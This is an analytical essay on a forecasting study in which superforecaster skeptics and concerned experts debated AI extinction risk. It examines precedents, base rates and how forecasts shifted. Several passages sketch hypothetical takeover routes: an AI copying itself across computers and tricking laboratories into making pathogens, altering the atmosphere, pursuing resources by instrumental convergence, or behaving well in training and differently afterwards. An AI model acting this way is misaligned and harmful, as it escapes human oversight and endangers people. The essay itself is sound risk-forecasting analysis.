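The skeptics also doubted that an AI would try to kill every human. Blake asked who would ever want to eradicate cockroaches from every inch of the earth. People kill the ones in their homes but don't hunt down the rest, most of which live nowhere near humans. Similarly, a tournament team argued that an AGI would have no reason to exterminate raccoons, or people living tribal lives in remote places, who could not threaten it.

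Ike said that humans had never intentionally wiped out a species because they saw it as a threat. Smallpox is an exception, if a virus counts. Kim, another skeptic, argued that there was a tension in the case for concern, because a more powerful AI has less need to exterminate humans, while a less powerful one is more likely to fail if it tries.

Pascal, from the concerned group, tested the comparison by asking Flint, a skeptic, whether it would matter if an AI could exterminate humanity with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said it would. Claire had been thinking of how people mostly leave ants alone, and wondered whether people still would if getting rid of every ant took so small a share of their resources.

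Pascal then suggested where the threshold might be. If AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, without any radically new technology, causing extinction would probably still take more than 0.1% of its resources. At 30% a year for more than 30 years, it probably wouldn't. Thirty years at 15% multiplies the economy by about 66, and 0.1% of that is about 7% of today's world output. Thirty years at 30% multiplies it by about 2,600, and 0.1% of that is more than two and a half times today's world output, enough for an AI to do things incidentally that no government could afford now.

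This moved the discussion from what humans do about cockroaches to how much power AI will eventually have, which was the real disagreement between the two sides. Pascal broadly agreed with the skeptics about how hard extinction would be to cause, and thought extinction extremely unlikely with current technology, at around 0.1%.

Concerned participants gave several other answers. Riley thought a very advanced civilization that didn't care about the consequences could cause extinction with the equivalent of a small laboratory. Vincent described an AI that was good at little besides hacking but could copy itself onto other computers and trick people or automated laboratories into making pathogens. Pascal imagined a slower route, in which AI won public support for changes that left very few people in places it couldn't reach, and kept excellent records of where those people were.

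The strongest objection to the skeptics' precedents is that an AI might not need to find people to kill them. One tournament team suggested that an AI could reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another that it could cool the planet for the benefit of its computers. Living in a remote place does not protect people from a change in the air. Even Ike made a related point, comparing such a disaster to the many species that humans have driven extinct without meaning to.

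Blake's partial reply was that humans could already make the planet uninhabitable by building several times as many nuclear weapons and detonating them together, but people would notice an AI attempting a project on that scale and would fight it. Blake worried more about viruses, poisons or tiny machines that someone could build quietly, but thought AI probably wouldn't be able to produce an extinction-level version by 2100. By this stage, the argument depended much more on a forecast about technology than on the cockroach precedent.

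### Dangerous technologies that humans have controlled

FRI asked the concerned participants for the skeptics' best arguments. According to FRI's summary, one theme in their answers was that humans had controlled other dangerous technologies and could do the same with AI. In their own posts, the skeptics mostly described how people would respond to AI and said little about particular technologies.

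James compared humanity to an immune system that would react if an AI did something bad, so a harmful incident alone would not be a reason for James to raise the forecast. Kim had become more confident in regulation after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, because governments were clearly paying attention. James also described a "warning paradox" in which AI safety researchers work harder on the problem the more worried they are, so their high forecasts were part of the reason for James's low one.

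Tournament teams focused on nuclear weapons. One argued that nobody would have a reason to put AI in charge of them. It said nuclear warfare involves delays that faster decisions can't remove, so AI would bring no benefit and would add the risk of misreading a sensor. Another team thought militaries were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected attack, and might hand decisions to AI in the mistaken belief that it was less likely to launch by accident. A third expected people to give AI control of important systems simply because it was efficient and convenient.

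Riley challenged the precedent most directly, arguing that the world had come very close to nuclear war several times and asking whether anyone thought the probability during the Cuban Missile Crisis had been only 0.1%. Riley added that nuclear weapons had spread despite efforts to stop them, governments had responded badly to climate change, and regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. Riley also thought companies had poor incentives, since a company would keep the profits while everyone shared the risk. It might therefore accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a much larger chance of great wealth. If ten companies each accepted a 1% chance, and the chances were independent, the total risk would be nearly 10%.

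A long peace is also weaker evidence of control than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one from 1945 to 2023 would still have been about 46%. We can't tell from the record whether people managed these weapons well or were moderately lucky.

Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median forecast in the tournament was a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. For anyone who accepts that forecast, the argument that people will manage AI as well as they have managed nuclear weapons offers limited reassurance.

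The precedent of nuclear weapons is stronger as an argument about extinction. People have lived with these weapons for decades, and the superforecasters thought they were very unlikely to cause extinction by 2100. But that forecast was probably low more because it is hard to kill everyone than because the weapons are managed well.

### How much each argument counted

The quotations show the range of arguments that skeptics considered, but they are poor evidence of how much any argument affected a forecast. Tournament teams wrote their summaries to cover their members' different views, so an argument could appear whether one person or everyone believed it. The team that proposed a colder planet listed it among the reasons for a lower forecast, apparently by mistake. In the follow-up, FRI chose which posts to quote, and it quoted talkative participants like Blake far more often than others.

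Some of the forecasts give a better idea. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% for AI to 1%. If they had been relying mainly on AGI arriving late, removing that reason should have brought them close to the experts, whose median on the same assumption was 6%. It closed only part of the gap, so the superforecasters must have had other reasons for optimism. (The second question asked about human extinction without specifying the cause, so the comparison is rough.)

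The argument about robots seems to have mattered less than the skeptics' comments suggest. In the follow-up, FRI asked whether they would change their estimates of existential catastrophe if, by 2030, an AI could follow instructions to assemble a complicated model car. Nine of the 11 skeptics said they would not. Flint was one of them, despite having written that extinction would first require AI with a major physical presence in people's lives. Assembling a model car falls far short of that, and participants spent only about ten minutes on the question, but it's still surprising that so few would have changed their estimates.

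The prospect of lethal technology moved the skeptics more. FRI asked what they would think if a panel of top superforecasters in 2030 were more than 90% sure that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. Five of the seven skeptics who answered said they would become more worried. This fits the emphasis on survivors in their written arguments, though their trust in other superforecasters may explain some of the effect.

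However, the difficulty of killing the last survivors can't explain most of the disagreement, because the two groups also gave very different probabilities for the death of 60% of humanity. Skeptics varied widely in how much weight they gave this difficulty. Dean, who agreed that killing 60% of people would be much easier than killing everyone, put the risk of the smaller disaster at 2.1% and of extinction at 1.5%. Hank thought the smaller disaster was four to five times as likely as extinction, and Blake, in the call with Wesley, thought it was 15 times as likely as existential catastrophe.

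## Precedents the concerned experts relied on

The concerned participants used fewer and larger-scale precedents than the skeptics, who reasoned mostly from things that had failed to happen. Their precedents were the spread of humans across the planet, the long-run growth of the world economy, and the recent progress of AI. The concerned participants also argued that any precedent is a weak guide to AI, which makes it harder to know how much weight they put on their own.

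### A more capable species

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. Wesley made a similar argument to Blake in their call. He accepted that only something extraordinary could disrupt humanity's course, but he thought that something able to do to humans what humans can do to chimps, dolphins or ants would qualify. If he saw evidence of it coming, he said, he would want to discuss the specifics rather than how long humans had been around.

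Teshi, who put the chance of extinction at around 60%, expected people to lose control to any AI significantly more capable than they are. Teshi also expected the AI's aims to determine the future of the planet, much as humans now shape most of the earth's surface more than other mammals do. The comparison is better evidence for a loss of control than for extinction, since thousands of other mammal species still exist.

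Wesley also used the analogy in an argument with Eve, a skeptic, about instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Eve had posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, an AI technical lead at the Russian company Yandex, that discusses a well-known thought experiment. A factory owner tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and the AI kills everyone so that nobody can interfere. Plakhov argued that engineers would instead ask for a lot of paper clips in a limited time at a limited cost. The reward would level off, so a quadrillion clips in a year could score worse than a billion in six months. He argued that a machine with this goal might steal, evade taxes or injure workers, but would have no reason to end the world.

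Wesley doubted that the two kinds of behavior were fundamentally different. He thought the same reasoning that leads to theft could, in a sufficiently powerful system, leave humans with very little control of their environment. "No infinities needed," he wrote, and pointed to the fate of the other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared. Eve replied that the technical papers he had cited didn't show how a system with limited goals would get from cheating to killing everyone.

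I think the analogy with early humans is most useful for showing that displacement may not require an unlimited goal. Early humans had no such goal, and other human species disappeared anyway. But a single case can only show that something is possible, and a forecaster also needs to know how often it happens.

#### What the base rate would be

The extinction rate depends on which species the forecaster counts. Several other human species were alive when *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, and none survives today. North America lost roughly 70% of its genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals around the end of the last ice age, including its mammoths, ground sloths and giant camels. Among mammals of all sizes, about 6% of species (about 350 of some 6,000) have died out in the past 126,000 years.

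These shares describe what happened after a more capable species arrived, so a forecaster must multiply them by the chance that something comparable arrives within the forecast period. The median skeptic expected that by 2450 AI would have as much power relative to humans as humans have relative to other species. If the annual chance of this is constant from 2023 and the cumulative chance reaches 50% by 2450, the chance by 2100 is 1 − 0.5^(77/427), or about 12%.

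| Species counted | Share lost | Implied risk by 2100, given a 12% chance of AI dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Other human species | 100% | 12% |
| Large mammals of North America (genera) | about 70% | 8% |
| All mammals | about 6% | 0.7% |

Even the lowest figure is seven times the skeptics' opening median of 0.1%. On this simple assumption about timing, late arrival alone can't explain their low estimates, so they must also have thought the analogy overstated the danger.

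They had some grounds for thinking so. The losses took place over thousands of years, whereas an AI that became dominant in 2090 would have ten years to cause a catastrophe that counted. The climate was also changing at the end of the ice age, and researchers still argue about how many of the extinctions humans caused. The record of other human species is especially murky. Some of them interbred with *Homo sapiens*, and many people alive today carry Neanderthal DNA, so "extinction" partly means merging into a larger population. (One concerned participant lowered an estimate during the study after finding this record less bleak than expected.)

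Africa kept far more of its large mammals than the Americas did, and a common explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them. Some skeptics expected people and AI to develop together and gradually merge, which would make Africa the better comparison. The concerned participants thought the Americas were closer, because they expected AI's abilities to increase much faster than people could adapt.

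Widening the class to all living things leaves the number of extinctions uncertain. According to *How many species has humanity driven extinct*, a discussion on LessWrong, researchers have fairly definitive figures for recent extinctions among mammals and birds, but an estimate for all species depends almost entirely on how one extends those figures to insects, plants, fungi and bacteria. Plants, for instance, seem to go extinct much less often than animals.

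The most systematic attempt to quantify the analogy came from outside the study. In May 2023, while the follow-up was still running, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collected possible base rates for catastrophe from superhuman AI. Its figures for the share of species that die out because a newly capable species arises ranged from 0 to 67%, and covered large animals lost soon after humans arrived, projected mammal extinctions, and island birds lost to invasive mammals. The paper also adjusted some of them for the fact that humans are exceptional. This matters because a forecaster who looks only at humans is using the most destructive example available.

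His weighted average was 6.7%, but his weighted geometric mean was 0.52%. A geometric mean multiplies the figures and takes a root, which gives very low figures much more influence. For example, the ordinary average of 50% and 0.5% is about 25%, but their geometric mean is 5%. Using 0.52% in the calculation above lowers the risk by 2100 to 0.06%, which is below the skeptics' median. The analogy can therefore support either side's forecast, depending on which animals one counts and how one averages the figures.

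#### What the skeptics said in reply

The skeptics pointed to the ants and cockroaches that people leave alone, and also questioned whether an AI would compete with humans at all. Blake agreed that competition for limited resources had historically driven extinctions, but thought a very intelligent AI could use kinds of power that are abundant elsewhere in the universe. He also saw no reason for an immortal machine without genes to want endless copies of itself, and suggested that it might be content with a few solar panels and some higher mathematics. Flint thought an AI in a hurry for resources should leave the earth quickly, because nearly all resources are elsewhere.

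Xander answered that an AI would need the earth's resources most at the start of its expansion, when it had the fewest. An FRI moderator added that people who had built one powerful AI could build another, which might compete with the first. Mammoths posed no such threat to humans, so the historical analogy may understate the danger in this respect.

Another reply was that people will design AI, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans wanted. Dean expected general intelligence to emerge from models trained on human data and shaped by human goals and values. One unnamed skeptic agreed that a vastly superintelligent AI would take power, but expected it to have "grown up" among human values because it would descend from earlier AIs that people had trained and restricted.

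Stella, a concerned participant, doubted that training on human data would be enough. People can predict an animal's behavior without thinking as the animal does. Similarly, a model might learn to behave like a human in every situation its training covers without having anything like human motives, and then act quite differently in a new situation.

I think the most important weakness in the analogy is that history has no example of a less capable species deliberately building a more capable one. The historical record therefore can't be used to estimate how much the builders' influence matters. Forecasters have to judge that from evidence about AI training, and the mammoth precedent adds little to that judgment.

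It's also unclear how much the analogy affected the concerned participants' forecasts. At the end of the study, FRI asked each side for its three best arguments. The themes it drew from the concerned group's answers included technical difficulty, competitive pressure and rapid progress, but not other species.

### Growth and feedback loops

The concerned participants also drew on economic history. One precedent participants raised was the Industrial Revolution, which shows that growth can speed up and stay faster. For most of history, the world economy grew by well under 1% a year. In recent decades it has grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. The follow-up's threshold for "transformative growth", 15% in a single year, would double it in five years if that rate continued. But the acceleration during the Industrial Revolution took generations, so it is better evidence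 that growth can change dramatically than that it can do so within a few years.

Some economists explain the long acceleration with models in which more people produce more ideas. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas in turn. In a simple version, with *A* for the level of technology and *R* for the number of people doing research, technology improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

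where *c*, *λ* and *φ* are constants. When *φ* is less than 1, each further percentage gain is harder to achieve, so growth slows unless the number of researchers rises. Suppose that *λ* is 0.75 and *φ* is 0.5. If the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate by about 29%. If better technology also doubles the number of researchers, the growth rate instead *rises* by about 19% with every doubling, and growth keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

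In this model, growth accelerates only if *λ* and *φ* add up to more than 1, so a feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee acceleration. If *φ* is 0, so that new ideas are harder to find, the growth rate falls by about 16% with each doubling, even though the number of researchers still doubles.

#### Kim, Xander and Dean

Kim, a skeptic, raised the same issue on the forum without the algebra, arguing that the concerned participants were too quick to assume that AI would speed up its own development. Kim pointed to earlier technologies that fed back on themselves without causing explosive growth. Books spread the knowledge that made it easier to write and print more books, trucks carried truck parts, computer chips helped people design better chips, and higher crop yields fed larger populations, who found ways to raise yields again. Borrowing terms from nuclear physics, Kim called these loops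 "subcritical" and explosive ones "supercritical", and argued that you can't tell which kind a loop is just from the fact that it exists.

Kim also argued that a shortage of smart people wasn't holding AI research back. Companies like OpenAI and DeepMind had a few hundred very smart people working on AGI, out of millions in the world. Society could already increase the effort a thousandfold but didn't because of the expense, so an AI researcher that cost about as much as a human one would change little. Kim acknowledged that a much cheaper one would be "a different story", and that being able to copy knowledge or switch workers on and off would be a huge advantage.

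Xander, from the concerned group, thought books and trucks were the wrong comparison because the main limit on economic growth had always been how fast people invented things. Xander argued that adding resources raises living standards once, while faster population growth has a lasting effect on technology. In the past, more people did more research, which produced more resources, which supported more people. This loop weakened in the 1960s, when population growth stopped following economic growth. Digital minds, which don't take 20 years to raise, could restart the loop and make it run much faster. Xander cited Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes how digital copies of human minds might double the world economy every few weeks, and a quantitative model by the researcher Tom Davidson that predicts explosive growth.

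On the second argument, Xander agreed that AI companies were limited by money, but said they were also limited by the time it takes to find people. Nobody had an untapped supply of excellent machine learning researchers. A company could try to recruit physicists, but it would have to identify the talented ones, persuade them to change careers and then train them. Even large companies that spent years on this usually did not double their supply of talent, let alone increase it a thousandfold.

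AI workers would avoid most of these problems, and Xander expected them to be cheap. Xander had seen estimates that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million, and the same money could supposedly run millions of copies. OpenAI was charging six cents for about 650 words, and Xander had used the model to write long programs for a dollar or two. If a company could hire top researchers for "pennies on the dollar", progress would speed up. The AI researchers would then improve themselves and soon surpass human level.

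Kim answered that Google had plenty of money to hire more AI researchers and chose not to, so it evidently didn't think the returns were high enough.

Dean, another skeptic, was 90% confident that OpenAI could not run millions of copies of GPT-4 constantly, which he thought would take more than a tenth of all the data center chips sold in the previous year. He suspected that OpenAI might even be selling access at a loss. He also expected that AGI would need to keep learning as it worked, which would cost more than running a finished model. In the same reply, he objected that data centers and chip factories take years to build.

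Xander and Dean may have disagreed less about the cost than it seems. At six cents per thousand tokens (word fragments), $40 million buys about 670 billion tokens. A million copies producing 20 tokens a second each would use these up in a little over nine hours. So the cost of one training run could pay for a million copies, as Xander said, even if no company could afford to keep them running, as Dean said.

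I find Xander more convincing on recruitment. Google's reluctance to hire shows that more human researchers weren't worth their salaries and the trouble of finding them, but it is weak evidence about the demand for equally good researchers at a hundredth of the price. Kim had already conceded most of this. But Xander assumed that cheap researchers would produce proportionally more progress, and Dean's shortages are a good reason to doubt that. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and a million AI researchers at one company would all compete for the same chips.

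The exchange improved on the original precedents by replacing the question of whether AI resembles trucks with checkable questions about prices and supply. It was less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe. Faster research makes dangerous AI more likely to arrive before 2100, but it doesn't show what such an AI would do, and participants in both groups disagreed about whether transformative growth would be a good or bad sign.

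At least one skeptic, Kim, understood the argument well. When asked for the concerned group's best points, Kim included the possibility that AGI could improve itself, which would make its future abilities hard to predict.

### Recent trends in AI

A forecaster can use AI's own recent past as a precedent, rather than older technologies. Xander did this more than anyone else Rosenberg and colleagues quote. Xander estimated that every two years, AI developers were becoming ten times as efficient and increased spending was contributing another factor of ten. If both trends continued from 2023 to 2030, the effective computing power behind the largest models would grow ten-million-fold.

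Xander also pointed to the fall in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. As loss fell, language models became useful for writing, programming and answering questions. Xander's argument implied that further reductions would bring further abilities. Pascal thought that extrapolating the trend in computing power led to "very dramatic conclusions" about how far AI could transform the world.

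Other concerned participants made more modest claims. Ume thought developers could build an AI far beyond human level by cleverly combining existing methods, as long as computing power kept growing, but didn't believe that computing power alone would be enough. Zoe thought that today's models might come close to humans if they had extra machinery for long-term planning and more kinds of sensory input.

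Several skeptics doubted that the trends measured the right thing. Gus thought that recent improvements were limited to particular domains and that AI would need new concepts, including a better grasp of causes, before it became an independent agent. Hank saw no clear path from current designs to general intelligence. Others expected developers to run out of useful training data. In follow-up interviews, two skeptics said they would change their views on AI progress if models could learn from sensory data the way people do, because they expected limited gains from training on more text.

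The skeptics were willing to use trend lines too. When Eve had to forecast the price of computing power, a subject she called very far from her area of understanding, she relied mostly on rough estimates of current trends. The two sides differed more over how far a trend can be extrapolated. It is reasonable to expect chips to keep improving steadily for another few years, but predicting an AI that can do most jobs requires a further argument, and predicting one that kills people requires yet another.

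Some trends also have to end. If developers had really spent $40 million on the largest training run in 2023 and increased this tenfold every two years, a single run would cost about $126 billion by 2030 and $12.6 trillion by 2034, more than a tenth of the world's annual output. Efficiency has no equally obvious limit, but nobody in the study showed that it could keep improving at the same rate once spending slowed. The trends are therefore much better evidence about the first decade than about the later decades up to 2100.

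Skeptics restated the precedent of unexpectedly fast AI progress more accurately than any of the concerned group's other precedents. James wrote that AI had recently progressed much faster than expected and that "there's reason to expect this to continue". Hank, Ike and Eve gave similar summaries. They evidently understood the argument but still thought it fell well short of implying a catastrophe.

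### When the precedents conflict

Wesley told Blake that reference classes mattered less here than in most forecasts, so he preferred to argue about AI directly. He thought the main question was whether the situation was stable, and he compared it to a car whose engine keeps getting more powerful while its accelerator is stuck and its brakes don't work. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed. One observer expects the driver to carry on, because that is what has happened so far. Another expects a crash, without being able to say exactly how it will happen, because the driver's reactions can't get any faster.

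Wesley's analogy explains well when a base rate fails, since a record of safe driving is a good guide to the future only if the conditions that produced it continue. But Wesley assumes that the engine is outrunning the driver, which the skeptics disputed. Pascal also relied on a premise they doubted. Pascal thought base rates would be of little use if AGI made the economy grow by 15% a year, and most of the skeptics didn't expect that to happen.

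Wesley had a better argument, which didn't depend on accepting his view of AI. Different reference classes suggest different starting probabilities, which "should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that the right precedents imply a risk of 0.1%, but gives a 10% chance to precedents that imply 25%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 2.6%. To stay below 0.2%, the skeptic would have to give the more worrying precedents a weight of at most about 0.4%, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about a choice of analogy.

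Averaging also lowers high estimates, though by a smaller factor. Someone who started at 25% and gave equal weight to the skeptics' precedents would end up at about half that. The argument is therefore much stronger against an estimate of 0.1% than against one of 25%, but it supports an estimate of a few percent or perhaps 10%, and most of the concerned group were well above that.

Freitas-Groff's weighted averages show how wide the conflict is. They ran from about 0.005% for known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids and supernovas, to 2.3% for serious defects in consumer products, 3.9% for inventions that once seemed threatening, and 6.7% for newly capable species. Some of these averages measure very different outcomes, such as a car recall and human extinction.

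The figures for inventions also show that a record without extinctions gives limited information about risk. He used a standard statistical starting assumption, related to Laplace's rule, under which the estimated chance of extinction from the next invention is 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* threatening inventions without an extinction. His lowest figure, 0.61%, corresponds to 81 inventions. Even if each invention had carried a 5.5% chance of ending humanity, people would have had about a 1% chance of surviving all 81. The record makes a very high risk per invention unlikely, but it can't distinguish well between 0.1% and 1%.

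Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep citing the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff thought the objection was informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results suggests a reasonable range, and listing the classes shows which precedent a forecaster must rely on to reach a given number. In this case, the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry.

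His overall starting estimates for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%, depending on the method. He called the work rough and encouraged readers to adjust the results in light of other arguments. The skeptics' 0.1% is within that range, and the concerned group's 25% is above it. The follow-up covered another 30 years and counted some disasters short of extinction, so its figures should be somewhat higher. To reach 25%, someone who began at 4% would still need evidence eight times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. Someone who began at 0.03% would need evidence about 1,100 times as likely.

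The concerned participants therefore can't justify their forecasts just by showing that base rates are unreliable. Not knowing the right starting point is a reason to avoid extreme confidence, including confidence that things will go badly. These participants also need a positive argument about AI, and such arguments have a poor record. Stella, although concerned, thought one of the skeptics' best points was that long chains of reasoning are often wrong when they use vague concepts and have no direct evidence behind them.

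Readers had much the same debate in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which it posted on a forum for effective altruists. One suggested that the concerned side relied on long arguments because it had to explain why the future would differ from the past, while skeptics could point out that nobody had ever built AGI or a technology capable of killing everyone. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned side, because complicated arguments about the future usually fail, whatever the reason for making them. The second reader added that if an argument barely changes the views of a group of skilled forecasters, that is strong evidence against it. I think it is moderate evidence, because those forecasters earned their records on short-run questions that often had good base rates.

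The skeptics restated the concerned group's complaint about base rates well. Blake summarized it as the skeptics being "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines", and Hank wrote that exponential growth is hard to model. But as another reader noticed, their answers left out the first item on the concerned group's list, that human survival would require many things to go right. Once the concerned participants had set base rates aside, they needed this argument to justify a high starting point. Without it, they seem mostly to be refusing to choose a starting point.

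## How far each side's estimates moved

The arguments about precedents changed few forecasts. In the follow-up, 15 of the 22 participants deliberately revised their estimates of existential catastrophe, but only two of them mentioned a historical comparison, and only one had revised a base rate. The others' reasons included new interest among policymakers and a calculation done for another question.

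### Four months of argument in the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants and despite the money offered for persuading others. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters who responded gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% at the end of the tournament. There is therefore no sign that the arguments had a delayed effect, although those who responded may have differed from the rest.

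Some participants blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. They recalled usually waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then they had forgotten their reasoning and had to rely on their notes. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. These problems could explain why discussion didn't close the gap, but not why the gap existed.

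McCluskey remembered one success, with a participant who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect. The participant came to think the problem might be solvable, but McCluskey suspected he had other doubts that he never got around to describing. If most skeptics had several independent reasons for a low forecast, answering one would have made little difference.

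Part of the gap may also have been unrelated to AI. People who gave higher forecasts for AI risk also tended to do so for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Disagreement about AI doesn't explain different forecasts for nuclear war, so some participants probably saw the world as more dangerous in general, or used small probabilities differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk. This could mean they had considered the other side more carefully. But people tend to assume others think as they do, which gives anyone with fairly typical views an advantage at this task.

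### Sixteen changed forecasts

For the follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues list each participant's first and last forecasts, with the reason for any change. The table shows the 16 forecasts that changed, including one correction of a typing error. The fourth column gives the factor by which the odds rose or fell.

| Group | First forecast | Last forecast | Change in odds | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
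| Concerned | 65% | 55% | ÷ 1.5 | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | ÷ 3.5 | Public awareness had grown, making a slowdown likelier |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | ÷ 1.3 | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | ÷ 1.4 | The record of other human species was less bleak than assumed |
| Concerned | 21% | 18% | ÷ 1.2 | The first forecast had ignored regulation |
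| Concerned | 4% | 2.4% | ÷ 1.7 | None |
| Skeptic | 3% | 2% | ÷ 1.5 | Regulation might make AI stagnate |
| Skeptic | 1.5% | 1% | ÷ 1.5 | Consistency with answers to another question |
| Skeptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | × 2.8 | A possible "Thucydides Trap", and AI that doesn't care about humans |
| Skeptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | ÷ 2.0 | The first forecast had been deliberately cautious |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.12% | × 1.2 | Uncertainty about how AI will develop |
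| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | × 2.0 | A closer reading of the definition, and developers' warnings |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | ÷ 5.0 | None for the fall |
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 0.07% | × 1.4 | 77 years is a long time |
| Skeptic | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | × 100 | Expected to raise it later anyway |
| Skeptic | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | n/a | Typing error |

Five concerned participants kept their forecasts (35%, 30%, 30%, 10% and 9%), and one skeptic stayed at 0.5%. No concerned participant became more worried.

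The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians shrank by about 20%, from 24.9 to about 19.9 percentage points. Measured in log odds, it shrank by only about 8%.

The log odds of a probability *p* are ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]. Evidence that multiplies a person's odds by a given factor adds the same amount to their log odds wherever they started, which makes log odds useful for comparing the two groups. The concerned experts' median began at −1.10 and the skeptics' at −6.91, a gap of 5.81. By the end, the medians were −1.39 and −6.72, a gap of 5.34. Someone at the skeptics' initial median would have needed about 8.4 independent pieces of evidence, each doubling the odds, to reach the concerned experts' initial median. Between the final medians, the number was about 7.7.

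Percentage points are more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, because they measure the change in expected harm. Log odds better measure how far the two sides persuaded each other, because a skeptic who doubles a forecast of 0.1% has changed their mind a good deal but closed almost none of the gap in percentage points. The skeptics account for less than 0.5% of the narrowing in percentage points, but 39% of it in log odds. The concerned participant who went from 4% to 2.4% also moved further in log odds than the one who went from 65% to 55%.

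Both measures use medians, and each median changed because of one person. If the participant who went from 25% to 20% had stayed put, the concerned median would still have been 25%. If the skeptic who went from 0.1% to 0.12% had stayed put, the skeptics' median would still have been 0.1%. The skeptics' mean actually fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%, while the concerned participants' mean fell from 28.4% to about 23.4%. (Rosenberg and colleagues give the latter as 23.8%, which doesn't quite match the individual forecasts.)

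The groups' estimates still didn't overlap at the end, but they came close. The lowest estimate among the concerned participants was 2.4%, and the highest among the skeptics was 2%.

### Why concerned participants became less worried

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, by a total of 55 percentage points. Three of them, whose forecasts fell by a combined 38 points, cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, which was more than half of the six participants' total decrease. That participant said the change was only partly due to the shift in public opinion, and mentioned a recent statement by most of the field's leading figures. This was evidently the May 2023 statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, which called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

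If these three people had kept their original forecasts, the concerned group's median would not have moved. The apparent convergence on that side therefore depends on the public reaction to GPT-4, and the same participants might have become less worried if they had spent those eight weeks reading the news instead.

The discussions may still have helped, though nobody in this group of three credited the skeptics. Some skeptics had argued that people would react to AI as they had to other dangers, and the participant who lowered their estimate from 21% to 18% admitted leaving regulation out of the original forecast. A call with a skeptic could have led the participant to notice that omission.

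The discussions most clearly affected the participant whose estimate fell from 65% to 55%. This person cited the forum and the flash forecasts, and had come to give more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans don't soon become extinct. The AI might need time to use up the earth's resources, or might keep some people alive to trade with distant aliens. The participant put a 10% chance on a takeover without extinction, the same size as the drop in their estimate. So the project seems to have changed this person's view of what would follow a takeover, without making AI seem much safer.

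Only one participant, whose forecast fell from 22.9% to 17.5%, revised a base rate. Their reference class was the disappearance of other human species after *Homo sapiens* arrived, and they found evidence that the record was "substantially less bleak" than they had thought. This evidence reduced the odds by a factor of 1.4. That is a reasonable response to a weaker precedent, and it shows that a forecast may change only a little even when someone accepts a correction to the history behind it. The remaining fall of 1.6 points had no explanation.

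### Why skeptics changed in both directions

Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected the typing error. The skeptic who went from 0.4% to 1.1% was worried about a period that they had not accounted for in the first forecast, when AIs would have growing control over humans but not yet clear superiority. This might create a "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. The same skeptic also now thought it more likely that an AI would have no connection with humans at all, or would pick up their aggressive traits.

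This rise was about an eighth as large in percentage points as the fall in the estimate of the person who had looked into other human species, but three times as large in log odds.

Several skeptics changed their forecasts because of arithmetic. One had worked through a series of questions by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the risk into steps, and arrived at about a hundredth of their existing forecast of 0.2%. This person admitted to having kept the forecast high partly out of a dislike of predicting 0%, but only halved it. Another expected to revise their forecast within seven years with a probability of about 50%, almost certainly upward, and realized that this meant the current forecast was probably too low. They raised it tenfold and later tenfold again, the second time with "very little in the way of logic". (FRI's table describes the second change as a reduction, apparently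 by mistake. The person had removed a zero from after the decimal point, not added one.)

Comparing only the first and last forecasts misses some movement in between. One skeptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3% after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came later, and after hearing warnings from people like Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to develop the technology. They then lowered it to 0.2% after working out that an economy below $1 trillion a year implied the death of at least 85% of the population. By then they also suspected that a military AI race might not increase the risk as much as they had thought, because separate national systems could check an AI that tried to seize power.

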